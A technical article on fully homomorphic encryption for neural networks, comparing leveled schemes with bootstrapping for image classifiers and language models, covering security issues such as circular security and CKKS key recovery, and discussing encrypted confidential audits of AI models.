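ReLU(x) = arcsin(sin 2πx)/4π + arcsin(−cos 4πx)/8π + 1/16

Here x is a value v between −1/4 and 1/4 plus an unwanted whole number, and the formula gives the ReLU of v. The first term is v/2 and the other two add up to |v|/2, so the sum is the familiar (v + |v|)/2. For x = 3.1, v is 0.1, and the three terms are 0.05, −0.0125 and 0.0625, which add up to 0.1. For x = 2.9, v is −0.1, so the first term becomes −0.05 and the sum is 0.

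An accurate ReLU uses about eight levels in RBOOT, compared with 14 to 20 when the server computes it separately. Bernstein's limit on polynomial approximations still holds, but the ReLU reuses the high-degree polynomial that the refresh has already computed for the sine. On four image classifiers, RBOOT was 2.77 times as fast as earlier polynomial methods and used 81% less memory.

Smooth activations add even less time. Agulló-Domingo and colleagues refreshed 16,384 numbers in 4.82 ms on an RTX PRO 6000, a workstation processor, and took 5.55 ms to refresh them while applying GELU. The activation added only 15% to the running time, although this was at seven digits of precision and with one level left.

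The server can also compute the linear layer during bootstrapping. Bootstrapping already multiplies by large matrices to move numbers between coefficients and slots, and the server can merge a convolution's weights into those matrices in advance. *BootNet* (Yang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) combines this with RBOOT, so that one bootstrapping per layer performs the convolution, the ReLU and the refresh. The shortcuts in a ResNet would normally add refreshes, but a schedule that splits and merges ciphertexts halves their number. On ImageNet classifiers, BootNet took 67 to 73% less time and used 76 to 90% less storage than Orion, and it matched the accuracy of the unencrypted network.

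A smaller version, BootNet-mini, runs at ring degree 32,768, which is also large enough for the smaller leveled networks of Chielle and colleagues. BootNet-mini has somewhat over 120 bits of security, slightly below the usual 128. In networks like BootNet-mini, the server refreshes at every layer and needs only enough levels to get from one refresh to the next, so the total number of levels no longer matters much.

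### Where to refresh a language model

Language models use more operations per block than image classifiers, and refreshing accounts for most of the running time. A designer can shorten that time by making each refresh faster, needing fewer refreshes, or running several at once.

Yu and colleagues' system, Cachemir, reduces the work per token with a key-value cache. A language model writes one token at a time, and attention compares each new token with all earlier ones. Ordinary systems store the intermediate results for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. Earlier encrypted systems couldn't do this well because they packed numbers into ciphertexts in ways that assumed a fixed text length. Cachemir's packing lets the server add each new token's results to an encrypted cache. For one block of Llama-3-8B at a length of 512 tokens, the estimated time on an ordinary processor fell from 32,088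 seconds with THOR's method, an earlier approach, to 478 seconds.

Cachemir also chooses where to refresh. Ciphertexts with more levels left are longer, so every operation on them takes more time. Multiplying by a weight matrix of Llama-3-8B takes 0.61 seconds at level 1 and 4.31 seconds at level 13. Cachemir therefore schedules the large matrix multiplications when few levels are left, refreshes a ciphertext only once its levels run out, and restores only as many levels as the computation needs before the next refresh. It can also refresh in the middle of a softmax or a normalisation, which earlier placement programs did not allow. This placement made a block only 1.1 times as fast, because it shortened the matrix multiplications but the refreshes still took 360 seconds.

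On an A100 graphics processor, one block took 3.02 seconds, including 1.78 for bootstrapping, so all 32 blocks take 97 seconds per token. With the polynomial approximations in place, Llama-3-8B matched the original at predicting text and on a test of whether two sentences mean the same (71.6% against 71.3%). The security margin is slightly thin, since the modulus has 1,763 bits, more than the 1,747 that Bossuat and colleagues allow at this ring degree.

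These timings exclude choosing the next token. The model outputs a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the token with the highest score has to be fed back into the model. Kanpak and Unat do this step on the server too. The server computes an encrypted list with a 1 in the chosen token's position and 0 elsewhere, then multiplies it by the model's table of token vectors to retrieve that token's vector without learning which token it is. When the two highest scores are close, approximation errors can make the server pick the second-highest.

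In Kanpak and Unat's design, the server refreshes a ciphertext at the start of a stage if it has fewer levels left than the stage needs. The number of levels left depends only on public facts such as the model's design and the length of the text, so the server knows the whole schedule before it starts. This let them remove work that doesn't affect the answer. For example, attention ignores later tokens, so the server can skip the refreshes for those tokens. They also packed several half-empty ciphertexts into one before refreshing, and added a cache.

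For GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with about 124 million weights, these measures cut refreshes per token from 11,751 to 1,072 and the time per token from 4,715 to 544 seconds on one H100 processor. The server also needed 1.29 hours to process the prompt before it produced the first token. Kanpak and Unat estimate that Llama-3-8B would need 4,260 refreshes per token, which would take at least 26 minutes.

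Much of this slowness comes from their bootstrapping software, which takes 368 ms per refresh. TurboFHE takes 18.8 ms on an H100 at the same ring degree, though with different parameters. At that speed, the 1,072 refreshes for GPT-2 small would take about 20 seconds instead of 395.

TurboFHE, a compiler that divides an encrypted calculation among several graphics processors, shows how much the software has improved. On a single A100, it ran THOR's published program for BERT-Base, a small language model that reads text but does not write it, in 24.6 seconds. THOR's designers had reported 602 seconds. TurboFHE also processed a Llama-3-8B prompt with 128 encrypted tokens in 85.3 seconds on one RTX PRO 6000 and in 21.6 seconds on eight.

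Eight processors were thus only about four times as fast as one. Splitting a single refresh over eight H100s gives a speed-up of only 1.63, because the processors have to exchange data partway through. Separate refreshes can run on separate processors, but softmax and normalisation need long chains of refreshes in which each has to wait for the previous one. Bootstrapping removes the depth limit on what the server can compute, but more hardware does little to speed up these chains.

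### Refreshing by the client

The client can also refresh a ciphertext by decrypting and re-encrypting it, as in Galanopoulos and colleagues' version of DNAGPT. This lets a system run a network of any depth without bootstrapping, so the depth limit applies only to bootstrapping-free systems where the server works alone.

The server can hide the value from the client by masking it first. If the encrypted value is 7, the server adds a random number to it under encryption, say 52, and sends the result. The client decrypts it to get 59, encrypts 59 afresh and returns it. The server then subtracts 52 under encryption, which leaves a fresh encryption of 7. The client has seen only a random-looking number, provided that the mask comes from a much wider range than the value.

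Masking works for a plain refresh, but it stops the client from computing an activation, because the client can't compute the ReLU of 7 from the masked value 59. The client can compute the activation if it sees the true value, as in DNAGPT, but then it learns about the model. If the client sees a linear layer's exact inputs and outputs, each token gives it one equation per output. A layer with 4,096 inputs has 4,096 unknown weights per output, so 4,096 sufficiently different tokens are enough to solve for all the weights.

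Hybrid protocols avoid this by having both parties compute the activation together while each holds only part of the value, such as the 59 and the 52. The server handles the linear layers with homomorphic encryption, then the two parties jointly compute the ReLU and get the result in masked form again. Many of these joint procedures use oblivious transfer, in which one party picks one of several messages without the other learning which. *HeFUN* describes an interactive method that uses only homomorphic encryption, with one protocol for ReLU and another for extending the depth. Its security proof assumes that both parties follow the protocol, and the test reported in its abstract used a four-layer network on handwritten digits.

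The main drawback is communication. An ordinary LLaMA-type block has at least four non-linear steps in a row, so a model with 32 blocks needs at least 128 exchanges per token. If a message takes 50 ms to travel to the client and back, network delay alone adds 6.4 seconds per token. The delay would be far shorter between two machines in the same building. Yu and colleagues add that the procedures burden the client's computer or else require a third party that both sides trust not to collude. Lim and colleagues warn that joint computation is hard to scale and needs careful design to avoid leaks.

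A milder arrangement involves the client only once per token. The server runs the whole model with bootstrapping, and the client decrypts the scores, picks the next token and sends it back encrypted. Kanpak and Unat found that this saved only 2.2% of the server's time for GPT-2 small. The client also had to stay online for 4.72 hours to get 16 tokens, even though the work was sent to a server to free the client from it.

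### Bel-0 and the question of practical use

On 30 November 2026, Belfort, a company that grew out of a cryptography group in Leuven, released a public preview of Bel-0, an encrypted chatbot that runs Llama 3.1 8B on eight Nvidia B200 processors. The chief executive, De Poorter (2026), reports in *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer* that it starts answering within five seconds and then writes about two tokens a second. Belfort's *Current limitations* gives a more exact speed of 1.7 tokens a second.

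| System | Task | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cachemir, February 2026 | Llama-3-8B, one token | One A100 | 97 s |
| Kanpak and Unat, October 2026 | GPT-2 small, one token, chosen under encryption | One H100 | 544 s |
| TurboFHE, November 2026 | Llama-3-8B, prompt of 128 encrypted tokens | Eight RTX PRO 6000 | 21.6 s |
| Bel-0, November 2026 | Llama 3.1 8B, one token | Eight B200 | 0.6 s |

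The rows measure different things on different hardware, so they give only a rough idea of the pace of progress. Still, running an 8-billion-weight model took a minute and a half per token in February and less than a second per token in November.

Bel-0's speed has outdated the judgement in Lim and colleagues' tutorial earlier in the year that encrypted language models remain far from practical deployment. It produces two tokens a second, which is slow for a conversation, but Belfort proposes it for work that can run overnight, such as classifying documents or extracting fields from them.

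The other limits are more serious. A request can have at most 513 tokens, including the answer, and the question can have at most 128, or roughly a hundred English words. A doctor who wanted a summary of a patient's history, the tutorial's own example, could not fit the history into the prompt. To handle longer texts, Belfort would have to spread the prompt and the cache over several ciphertexts, change the attention calculation and retune the precision. Bel-0 also doesn't retain earlier exchanges, so the user can't ask a follow-up question. Belfort acknowledges that the model is far weaker than the leading ones.

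Bel-0 serves one user at a time, so each request occupies all eight processors. Belfort estimates that several users sharing one B200 could get 2,800 tokens per dollar, or about $360 per million tokens. Providers sell the same model unencrypted for well under a dollar per million tokens. A hospital might pay the difference for a few very sensitive documents, but few customers would pay it for everyday work.

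The public preview does not yet provide the privacy it is meant to demonstrate. De Poorter writes that only the user holds the key, but Belfort says all users of the preview share one secret key, and it has published the seed that generates it. Anyone who intercepts a question can therefore decrypt it, and Belfort warns users not to enter sensitive data. Users share a key to save storage. The server needs about 45 GB of evaluation keys for every secret key, so a thousand users with their own keys would need about 45 TB. Testers have already run Bel-0 with individual keys, so the method doesn't require a shared one. Belfort also offers no proof that the server ran the right model, which matters more to an auditor than to a doctor.

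Bel-0 is strong evidence about depth. It runs 32 blocks in the memory of eight processors, whereas the keys alone for a leveled version of He and colleagues' model would take tens of terabytes. The tutorial's doubts about practical use still apply to long documents, many users and strong models. Belfort plans encrypted models with 27 and 70 billion weights, and aims to use its own hardware to make them cheaper than running a model in-house by 2029. Faster individual refreshes would help most, since TurboFHE's measurements suggest that adding processors brings diminishing returns.

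## Larger parameters or refreshing: cost and security compared

Bel-0 refreshes its ciphertexts and runs 32 transformer blocks, while Chielle and colleagues ran image classifiers of 20 and 32 layers without any refresh. Somewhere between those depths, refreshing becomes faster than enlarging the parameters. A simple model can estimate that point by comparing how much a leveled scheme slows down with depth to the roughly constant time a refresh takes.

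### How the cost of depth grows

Key switching, which follows each rotation and each multiplication of two ciphertexts, often takes the largest share of the computation in CKKS, according to *Towards Deep Encrypted Training* (Njungle, Jahns and Kinsy, 2026). Its running time is roughly proportional to the ring degree times the number of primes in the modulus, and greater depth increases both. The table uses 38 bits per level, three pieces for key switching and the security limits of Bossuat and colleagues. The last row goes beyond their tables and assumes that the permitted modulus keeps growing in proportion to the ring degree.

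| Levels | Total modulus | Ring degree | One evaluation key | Time of one key switch (relative) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 840 bits | 32,768 | 21 MB | 0.2 |
| 32 | 1,676 bits | 65,536 | 82 MB | 1 |
| 68 | 3,500 bits | 131,072 | 344 MB | 4.3 |
| 137 | 6,996 bits | 262,144 | 1.4 GB | 17 |

Doubling the depth thus makes keys about four times as large and key switches about four times as slow. Measurements agree with this. Ebel and colleagues halved the depth of a small digit classifier, which let them reduce the ring degree from 16,384 to 8,192, and the running time fell from 0.97 to 0.23 seconds. When Li, He and colleagues, whose system appears below, doubled the ring degree of an encrypted network and lengthened its modulus by only 5%, the running time rose from 135 to 257 seconds. That is a factor of 1.9, close to the 2.1 expected from the model.

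A scheme that refreshes can stay at ring degree 65,536 whatever the depth, and only the number of refreshes grows. Orion places 37 refreshes in ResNet-20, 61 in ResNet-32 and 217 in ResNet-110, which is two more for each additional layer. The total running time per refresh is also steady, at 16 or 17 seconds. ResNet-20 took 618 seconds with ReLU and 37 refreshes, and 301 seconds with SiLU, a smoother function, and 19 refreshes.

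### An illustrative crossover

Let one unit of work be a key switch at ring degree 65,536 with 32 levels left, and suppose that a network needs w key switches per level. In a leveled scheme with L levels, the first key switch costs about (L/32)² units, because the ring degree and the number of primes both grow with L. The server drops the primes one by one, so the average key switch costs half as much. The total is

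w × L × (L/32)² / 2 = wL³/2048

For the refreshed scheme, suppose that each refresh leaves 13 usable levels, as in Cachemir, and costs 100 units. The second figure comes from *Rational Levels*, an article on a personal website that gives only an order of magnitude. Between refreshes the ciphertext has 6.5 levels left on average, so a key switch costs 6.5/32, or 0.2 units. The refreshes add 100/13 = 7.7 units per level, for a total of

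L × (0.2w + 7.7)

The two totals are equal when

L² = 2048 × (0.2 + 7.7/w)

Orion's ResNet-20 uses 836 rotations. With quadratic activations, it would also need 19 squarings and have about 39 levels, so w = (836 + 19)/39, or about 22 operations per level. The crossover is then at 34 levels. It falls to 28 levels if a refresh takes 50 units and rises to 43 if a refresh takes 200.

The change is more abrupt than in the formula because the ring degree has to be a power of two. At 32 levels, the leveled scheme needs about 350 units and the refreshed one 390. At 33 levels, the leveled scheme has to move to ring degree 131,072 and needs 750 units, while the refreshed one needs 400. So for a network like this one, it is better to refresh only when the calculation does not fit into ring degree 65,536.

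The crossover also depends on how the designer packs the data. Chielle and colleagues give each channel its own ciphertext, so each channel would need its own refresh. A 3 × 3 convolution takes eight rotations per ciphertext and the squaring takes one more key switch, so w is only about 4.5, and the crossover rises to about 60 levels. This estimate is probably too high because the model leaves out the thousands of multiplications by known weights. ResNet-32, the deepest network they ran without refreshing, uses as much of the modulus as 43 of the model's levels.

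In the model, the extra room in a larger ciphertext stays empty. A client with many inputs or a network with large layers could fill it. Filling it barely changes the crossover for w = 22 (35 levels instead of 34), but it matters a great deal for deep networks. At the 2,336 levels of the 32-block LLaMA-type model, a leveled scheme would do about 70 times as much work as a refreshed one if every ciphertext were full, and nearly 5,000 times as much if the extra room stayed empty.

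### Measured results for ResNet-20

ResNet-20 on encrypted CIFAR-10 images is the best available test of the model because many groups have run it. The table includes three older bootstrapped programs, by Lee and colleagues (2022), Kim and Guyot (2023) and Rovida and Leporati (2024), with times taken from *Pacifo* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026). It also includes Fhelipe, a compiler that Ebel and colleagues reran on Orion's machine, and *NPUFHE* (2026), which describes encrypted inference on Huawei's Ascend AI processors.

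| System | Refreshes | Hardware | Time per image | Memory | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chielle and colleagues | none | 128-core server | 314 s | 194 GB | 94.01% |
| Khattab and Bouzar-Benlabiod | none | – | ran out of levels after 556 s | – | no result |
| Lee and colleagues | yes | 1 CPU thread | 2,271 s | – | 91.31% |
| Fhelipe | 58 | 1 CPU thread | 1,468 s | – | – |
| Ebel and colleagues (Orion), ReLU | 37 | 1 CPU thread | 618 s | – | 93.4% |
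| Ebel and colleagues (Orion), SiLU | 19 | 1 CPU thread | 301 s | – | 91.7% |
| Kim and Guyot | yes | 4 CPU threads | 368 s | – | 90.32% |
| Rovida and Leporati | yes | 8 CPU threads | 427 s | 15 GB | 91.67% |
| *NPUFHE* | 19 | Ascend processor | 9.9 s | – | 92.21% |
| Njungle and colleagues, 512 images at once | yes | 32-core server | 8.9 s | 99 GB | – |
| Li and colleagues (Pacifo), 3 of 9 blocks encrypted | 6 | 8 CPU threads | 135 s | – | 92.58% |
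| Li and colleagues (Pacifo), 1 of 9 blocks encrypted | 2 | 8 CPU threads | 17 s | – | 88.19% |

The leveled network of Chielle and colleagues has the highest accuracy and is faster than most of the bootstrapped programs on ordinary processors. But the hardware differs too much for these times to show which method takes less computation. The NPUFHE program, which follows Rovida and Leporati's network design, took 811 seconds on an ordinary processor and 9.9 seconds on an Ascend chip, with the same network and 19 refreshes each time. Li and colleagues report 427 seconds for Rovida and Leporati's own program, while Njungle and colleagues report 331.

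Chielle and colleagues ran their leveled program on a server with 128 cores, while Orion ran on a single thread. If the leveled program kept all the cores busy, it used about 40,000 core-seconds, compared with Orion's 618. Chielle and colleagues also ran two bootstrapped rivals on their own server, but they used the published programs unchanged, and Li and colleagues list one of these, by Lee and colleagues, as single-threaded. The leveled program may therefore have had far more processing power even on the same machine.

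It is fairer to compare how much each system slows down as the network gets deeper, since each system's hardware stays the same. From ResNet-20 to ResNet-32, the leveled system took 5.8 times as long, or 5.0 times without the weight grouping that speeds it up. The model predicts 5.2 times, based on 1.6 times as many levels, 1.6 times as many primes and twice the ring degree. Orion needs only 1.65 times as many refreshes for the same step, so it would take about 1.65 times as long if the time per refresh stayed constant. Even if the leveled system is faster at 20 layers, refreshing will overtake it before the networks get much deeper.

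Pacifo's times are low mainly because it encrypts only part of the network. Li and colleagues start from a public, pretrained ResNet-20 and retrain only its last blocks. The client runs the unchanged blocks locally, encrypts the result and sends it to the server, which runs the retrained blocks. With three encrypted blocks, this takes about 45 seconds per block. At that rate all nine would take about 405 seconds, close to the 427 seconds of Rovida and Leporati's program on the same processor. The method protects the client's image and the retrained weights, but it only works if the owner is willing to make most of the model public.

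According to the model, Pacifo also seems to refresh unnecessarily. Each of its layers uses one level for the convolution and two for a quadratic activation, so three blocks use 18 levels, plus a few for the last steps. Ring degree 65,536 provides 32 levels without any refresh. Refreshing took 43% of the time in a typical block, so a leveled version might well be faster.

Njungle and colleagues get their low time per image by processing 512 images together, which takes about 76 minutes. The method would suit a hospital with hundreds of scans, or an evaluator with a large set of test images, but not someone who needs one result quickly.

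The accuracy figures are also only roughly comparable. Li and colleagues tested all 10,000 images, while Ebel and colleagues tested a random 1,000, which leaves a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points.

The leveled system does clearly worse only on memory. It needs 194 GB, while Rovida and Leporati's program needs 15 GB. Much of this difference comes from giving each channel its own ciphertext, though, not from avoiding refreshes.

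### Encrypting a key under itself

Security may matter more than speed to someone with very sensitive data. To allow refreshing, the client publishes a copy of its secret key encrypted under that same key. The usual definition of security covers only messages an outsider could choose, and outsiders don't know the key, so this case falls outside it.

A contrived example of this gap is a secure scheme modified to output the secret key unencrypted whenever the message is the secret key itself, and to encrypt every other message as before. No outsider can trigger the exception, so the scheme still meets the usual definition of security. But the first time the client encrypts its key under itself, anyone who sees the output can read the key.

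Circular security is the assumption that a scheme stays secure when its secret key is encrypted under its own public key and published. Cryptographers know of no attack that exploits circularity in the lattice schemes people use, but they have not proved those schemes circular-secure assuming only that learning with errors is hard.

Leveled schemes can avoid the circular security assumption. Brakerski, Gentry and Vaikuntanathan, in *(Leveled) Fully Homomorphic Encryption without Bootstrapping*, describe BGV as the first fully homomorphic scheme that does not need it. BGV uses a new secret key for each level, and each evaluation key encrypts information about one level's secret key under the next level's key, so no secret key is encrypted under itself. GSW without bootstrapping needs no evaluation keys.

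Most CKKS software gives up this advantage to save memory. It uses one secret key at every level, so the evaluation key for multiplication is an encryption of the secret key's square under the secret key itself. The rotation keys are encryptions of rearranged versions of the secret key, which requires a similar circular assumption. Chielle and colleagues built their system on Microsoft's SEAL library, which works this way, so their networks depend on the assumption even though they never refresh.

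A refreshed scheme could also avoid circularity by switching to a new secret key at each refresh. But the client would then have to decide in advance how many refreshes to allow, which brings back the depth limit. Each new secret key would also need its own set of evaluation keys. Bel-0 uses about 45 GB of them per secret key, so even one new secret key per block would take 1.4 TB.

A leveled scheme's larger modulus need not reduce security, because the client raises the ring degree to keep 128-bit security against conventional attacks. Refreshing can weaken security if it uses sparse keys, in which most entries are zero. Li and colleagues use them because they keep the unwanted multiples small and reduce the computation refreshing requires. But sparse keys also give an attacker fewer possibilities to search, so the modulus limits for ordinary keys don't apply to them.

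### Ring degree and the new lattice attack

The quantum algorithm Anthropic published on 30 November 2026 makes the ring degree a security concern. It applies to module lattices, in which the secret consists of k polynomials with n coefficients each, where n is the ring degree. A designer can raise security by increasing either number. ML-KEM, the US key-exchange standard, raises k, while homomorphic encryption usually keeps k at 1 and raises n.

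According to CIRG, the algorithm runs in time n^(log n · poly(k)), so the exponent grows quickly with k but only logarithmically with n. Doubling n at the same modulus roughly squares the work of a conventional attack, but it multiplies the new algorithm's work by only a fixed power of n. A larger ring is still harder to attack, but it adds much less security than designers assumed.

Refreshing has the advantage here because it allows a smaller ring degree. A refreshed CKKS scheme can keep the ring degree at 65,536 or below, and TFHE uses only one or two thousand, whereas a leveled scheme must raise it to gain depth. If someone turned the algorithm into a practical attack, the deepest leveled schemes would fall furthest short of their intended security.

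Nobody can yet turn this into a maximum safe depth. CIRG's cost estimate covers only the smallest standard parameters, not those for homomorphic encryption. Extrapolating from the standards would be unsafe because, as Ryan points out, the modulus, the size of the errors and the number of polynomials all strongly affect whether an attack succeeds. A CKKS modulus can have thousands of bits, compared with 12 for ML-KEM.

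CIRG expects the attack to improve soon. It recommends that users of the standards choose the highest security level that is practical for them and build systems that can switch schemes quickly. Homomorphic schemes could also follow the standards and use several polynomials of lower degree, but each ciphertext would then hold fewer numbers. Unstructured lattices, as in plain GSW, would avoid the problem, and some of Anthropic's other results strengthen the case for their security.

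### Sharing a decrypted result

In 2021, Baiyu Li and Daniele Micciancio found a weakness in CKKS that is unrelated to depth. CKKS keeps the error as part of its approximate result, so anyone who sees the result also sees the error.

The small example from the explanation of bootstrapping shows why this is dangerous. The ciphertext was (5, 11, 9, 7), and the client got 9 modulo 16, which it rounded to 8. Suppose that it published the unrounded 9 instead, as CKKS would. Anyone with the ciphertext could then subtract 9 from 7, which gives 14 modulo 16, and learn that

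5s₁ + 11s₂ + 9s₃ = 14 (mod 16)

holds exactly. Without errors, a few such equations are usually enough to find the key by ordinary algebra. In the ring version, a single ciphertext gives as many equations as the key has unknowns, so one shared result can be enough. Li and Micciancio recovered keys this way from the main open-source libraries.

The attack works on both leveled and refreshed CKKS, but only if the attacker has a ciphertext and its decrypted result. A patient who decrypts a diagnosis and tells nobody is safe from this attack, but an evaluator who decrypts a model's score and sends it to the model's owner is vulnerable because the owner also has the ciphertext.

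The standard remedy, known as noise flooding, is to add a much larger random error to the result before sharing it. This hides the original error, but if the new error is 2³⁰ times as large, the result loses 30 bits of precision. The sample CKKS setting of Bossuat and colleagues has only about 22 bits of precision, so the client would have to reserve up to one more 38-bit level of the modulus for the final result.

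The added error must be large enough to hide the worst error the calculation could produce. If the client sizes it for the typical error, an attacker who chooses unusual inputs may still be able to recover the key. Publishing a rounded score or only the predicted class also reveals less, but a value close to a rounding boundary can still reveal something about the error. Exact schemes such as BGV avoid the problem as long as decryption almost never fails.

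## What a confidential audit needs from the encryption

A patient who sends an encrypted question to a diagnostic model only needs to know that the operator can't read it. An auditor also needs to know which model answered, and usually has to show the result to other people, including the model's owner. The owner wants the auditor to learn the result of the test and nothing else about the model.

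In *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, Bluemke, Collins and colleagues list five requirements for exchanges such as a confidential audit and illustrate them with a posted letter.

| Requirement | In a letter | In an audit |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | The envelope | Whoever computes can't read the test questions or the weights |
| Output privacy | Leaving out personal details | Nobody can work back from the results to the questions or the weights |
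| Input verification | The signature | The test used the agreed model and questions |
| Output verification | A wax seal | The reported result came from the agreed calculation |
| Flow governance | A safe that only the recipient can open | Nobody can change the rules or run extra tests alone |

They list homomorphic encryption only as a tool for input privacy. Depth affects how much computation this privacy takes, but extra levels would not meet the other four requirements, so an audit can fail even if the encrypted network runs perfectly.

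The depth depends on which party encrypts which data. The last column of the table counts levels beyond the one that a linear layer normally uses.

| Arrangement | Who computes | Who can decrypt | What stays hidden | Extra levels per linear layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor encrypts the prompts | Developer, with readable weights | Auditor | Prompts and answers from the developer, weights from the auditor | 0 |
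| Developer encrypts the weights | Auditor or a hosting company | Developer | Weights from whoever computes | 0 to 2 |
| Both encrypt, with a split key | Neutral host | Auditor and developer together | Everything except the final score | 0 to 2, plus the grading |

### Encrypted prompts and readable weights

If the auditor encrypts the prompts, the audit is ordinary private inference with the auditor as the client. *Comparison of Fully Homomorphic Encryption and Garbled Circuit Techniques* (2025) describes the usual protocol, in which the two sides communicate only to set up the keys, send the inputs and return the outputs. The developer never sees the prompts, so it can't train on them.

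An auditor's encrypted queries need the same multiplicative depth as any other user's. Without refreshing the ciphertexts, a developer could offer an audit of an image classifier with 20 or 32 layers, but auditing a 32-block language model requires refreshing them.

With refreshes, speed determines how large the test can be. Suppose an auditor sends 1,000 prompts and the model writes 500 tokens in reply to each. At De Poorter's figure of two tokens a second for Bel-0, the 500,000 tokens take 250,000 seconds, or about 69 hours. At Belfort's 1.7 they take 82 hours. Other tests would take much more or much less time at two tokens a second:

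| Test | Tokens written | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 multiple-choice questions, one token each | 1,000 | at most 1.4 hours |
| 1,000 prompts, 500 tokens each | 500,000 | 69 hours |
| The same prompts, ten answers to each | 5 million | 29 days |
| 1,000 prompts, 10,000 tokens of reasoning each | 10 million | 58 days |

The first row assumes that every answer takes the full five seconds that Bel-0 may need before its first token. Bel-0 could not run the other tests unchanged, because its 513-token limit includes the prompt. A 500-token answer would leave 13 tokens for the question.

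Three days is not long for a formal audit, and the auditor can shorten it with more hardware. The prompts are independent, so ten sets of eight processors would finish in about seven hours. The network traffic would also be manageable, since by Belfort's figures a 500-token exchange takes about 5 MB. The whole test would take 5 GB, plus a single 45 GB upload of evaluation keys. The problem is size, because Bel-0 runs only 8 billion weights and the models that most need auditing are much larger.

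### Encrypted weights on someone else's computer

A developer may instead let an outsider run the model, provided the outsider can't copy it. *FAME* (Xu, Kannan and Prasanna, 2025) describes a company that uploads an encrypted model to a cloud service, which runs it on encrypted inputs from several data owners. The paper notes that most work on faster encrypted computation leaves the model unencrypted.

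The host stores a fixed set of ciphertexts and uses them for every question, so the developer can't switch models halfway through the test. But the host can't tell whether these ciphertexts encrypt the model the developer sells to the public.

A confidential audit is difficult because someone has to decrypt the results. Anyone with the secret key can read the weights, so the developer has to keep it. An auditor who runs the encrypted model then gets answers that only the developer can decrypt, and the developer could misreport them. The auditor could hide each answer by adding a random number before sending it for decryption, as in a masked refresh by the client. But then the developer couldn't tell what it was decrypting, so a dishonest auditor could send encrypted weights instead of answers. At 32,768 weights per ciphertext, the auditor could recover all 8 billion with about 244,000 requests.

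Encrypted weights also increase the depth, because moving numbers into the right positions uses extra levels. The multiplication itself uses no extra levels. In CKKS, as *Felid* notes, multiplying a ciphertext by either an unencrypted number or another ciphertext uses one level.

Take a layer with two inputs x and y, which computes ax + by and cx + dy. If the developer packs the weights row by row, the server multiplies (a, b, c, d) by (x, y, x, y) and gets (ax, by, cx, dy). It then adds a copy of the result shifted by one place:

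(ax + by, by + cx, cx + dy, dy + ax)

Only the first and third entries are correct. The server removes the other two by multiplying by (1, 0, 1, 0), which uses a second level.

The server can avoid this step if the developer packs the weights by diagonals before encrypting them. The server then multiplies (a, d) by (x, y), multiplies (b, c) by the swapped inputs (y, x), and adds the results to get (ax + by, dy + cx). This uses one level, the same as with unencrypted weights.

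Other methods use more levels to reduce the number of ciphertexts or to multiply whole matrices at once. *ReBoot*, which describes training small networks under encryption, alternates between layers that need such a mask and use two levels and layers that need no mask and use one. The matrix product in *Network and Compiler Optimizations for Efficient Linear Algebra Kernels* (2025) uses two levels, one to pick out rows and columns and one to multiply them. Xu and colleagues' product uses three, because the server rearranges both matrices, lines up the pieces and then multiplies.

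The extra levels matter most in networks that use few levels elsewhere. Chielle and colleagues' ResNet-20 has 39 multiplications in sequence, 20 of them by weights. One extra level for each of those 20 would bring the total to 59 levels, or about 1,240 bits of modulus at 21 bits per level, and would double the ring degree to 65,536. He and colleagues' LLaMA-type model uses 73 levels per block, mostly for normalisation, and none for its weights, which are all −1, 0 or 1. Encrypting the weights would add at least four levels per block (5%), one for each linear layer in sequence, and up to 12 (16%) with Xu and colleagues' method.

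Storage grows much more. Even with one level left, a ciphertext that holds 32,768 weights at ring degree 65,536 takes about 1.3 MB, so the 8 billion weights of Llama 3.1 8B would need about 310 GB, compared with 16 GB unencrypted at two bytes each.

Published examples are correspondingly small. *Volley Revolver* (Chiang, 2025) describes a way to pack images and weights so that a server can run a convolutional network without seeing either. *fhe-llm-demo*, a personal coding project, hides a language model's weights and the user's question from the computer that runs the model. The model has one block, a vocabulary of 65 tokens and 20 memorised question-and-answer pairs. Its author presents it as a demonstration rather than a useful model.

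### A neutral host and a split key

The auditor and the developer can each generate a share of the secret key, so neither has to hold all of it. They can then publish a joint public key and encrypt the prompts and the weights under it. A neutral host runs the model without being able to read anything.

Two parties can decrypt the ciphertext from the bootstrapping example if each holds a share of the key. The key was (1, 0, 1) and the ciphertext was (5, 11, 9, 7), with all arithmetic modulo 16. Suppose the auditor's share is (9, 4, 3) and the developer's is (8, 12, 14), which add up to the key modulo 16. Each party multiplies the numbers in its share by the first three numbers of the ciphertext, in order, and adds the products. The auditor gets 116, or 4 modulo 16, and the developer gets 298, or 10. Subtracting the sum of these results, 14, from the last number of the ciphertext, 7, gives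 9 modulo 16. This is closer to 8 than to 0, so the bit is 1. In real schemes, each party adds a small random error to its result, because otherwise a few such results would reveal its share.

The developer should send its number first, because whoever receives the other party's number first can work out the score and then refuse to continue.

yp-edu proposed this arrangement in 2024 to make test sets public without spoiling them. Developers collect training text from all over the web, and published test questions end up in it. The common remedies are to keep the questions private or to plant markers that reveal whether a model has trained on them. Neither helps much once the questions go to the developer unencrypted, because it can save them. An encrypted test set avoids this, and the split key protects the developer too, because it might not want anyone to know which questions its model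 got wrong.

A host that can't read the answers has to grade them under encryption, which adds depth. For a multiple-choice question with four options, it checks whether the model's score for the right option is higher than each of the other three. An accurate polynomial comparison takes about 13 levels, and the host can run all three in parallel. Multiplying their results takes two more levels, and adding up the grades takes none. Grading therefore uses about 15 levels, roughly as many as one accurate ReLU, however many questions there are. Free-text answers are much harder to grade. Evaluators often use a second language model for this, and the host would have to run that under encryption too.

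yp-edu also proposed a business model. A law would require certificates, developers would pay an approved evaluator to issue them, and a regulator would own and approve the test data. The regulator is there because an encrypted test set raises a new problem of trust, since the developer can't check that the questions are fair. The scheme needs a new key for every model because the joint key contains the developer's share, so the evaluator would have to encrypt the whole test set again each time.

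Both parties see the decrypted score and can obtain its ciphertext, so with CKKS they also need noise flooding to protect the key.

### Which model answered?

A developer who receives an auditor's encrypted prompts can run them on any model and still return a valid ciphertext. Belfort concedes this about its own server and correctly adds that ordinary cloud services don't prove which model they ran either. That comparison is fair for a customer, but an audit should not depend on trusting the developer.

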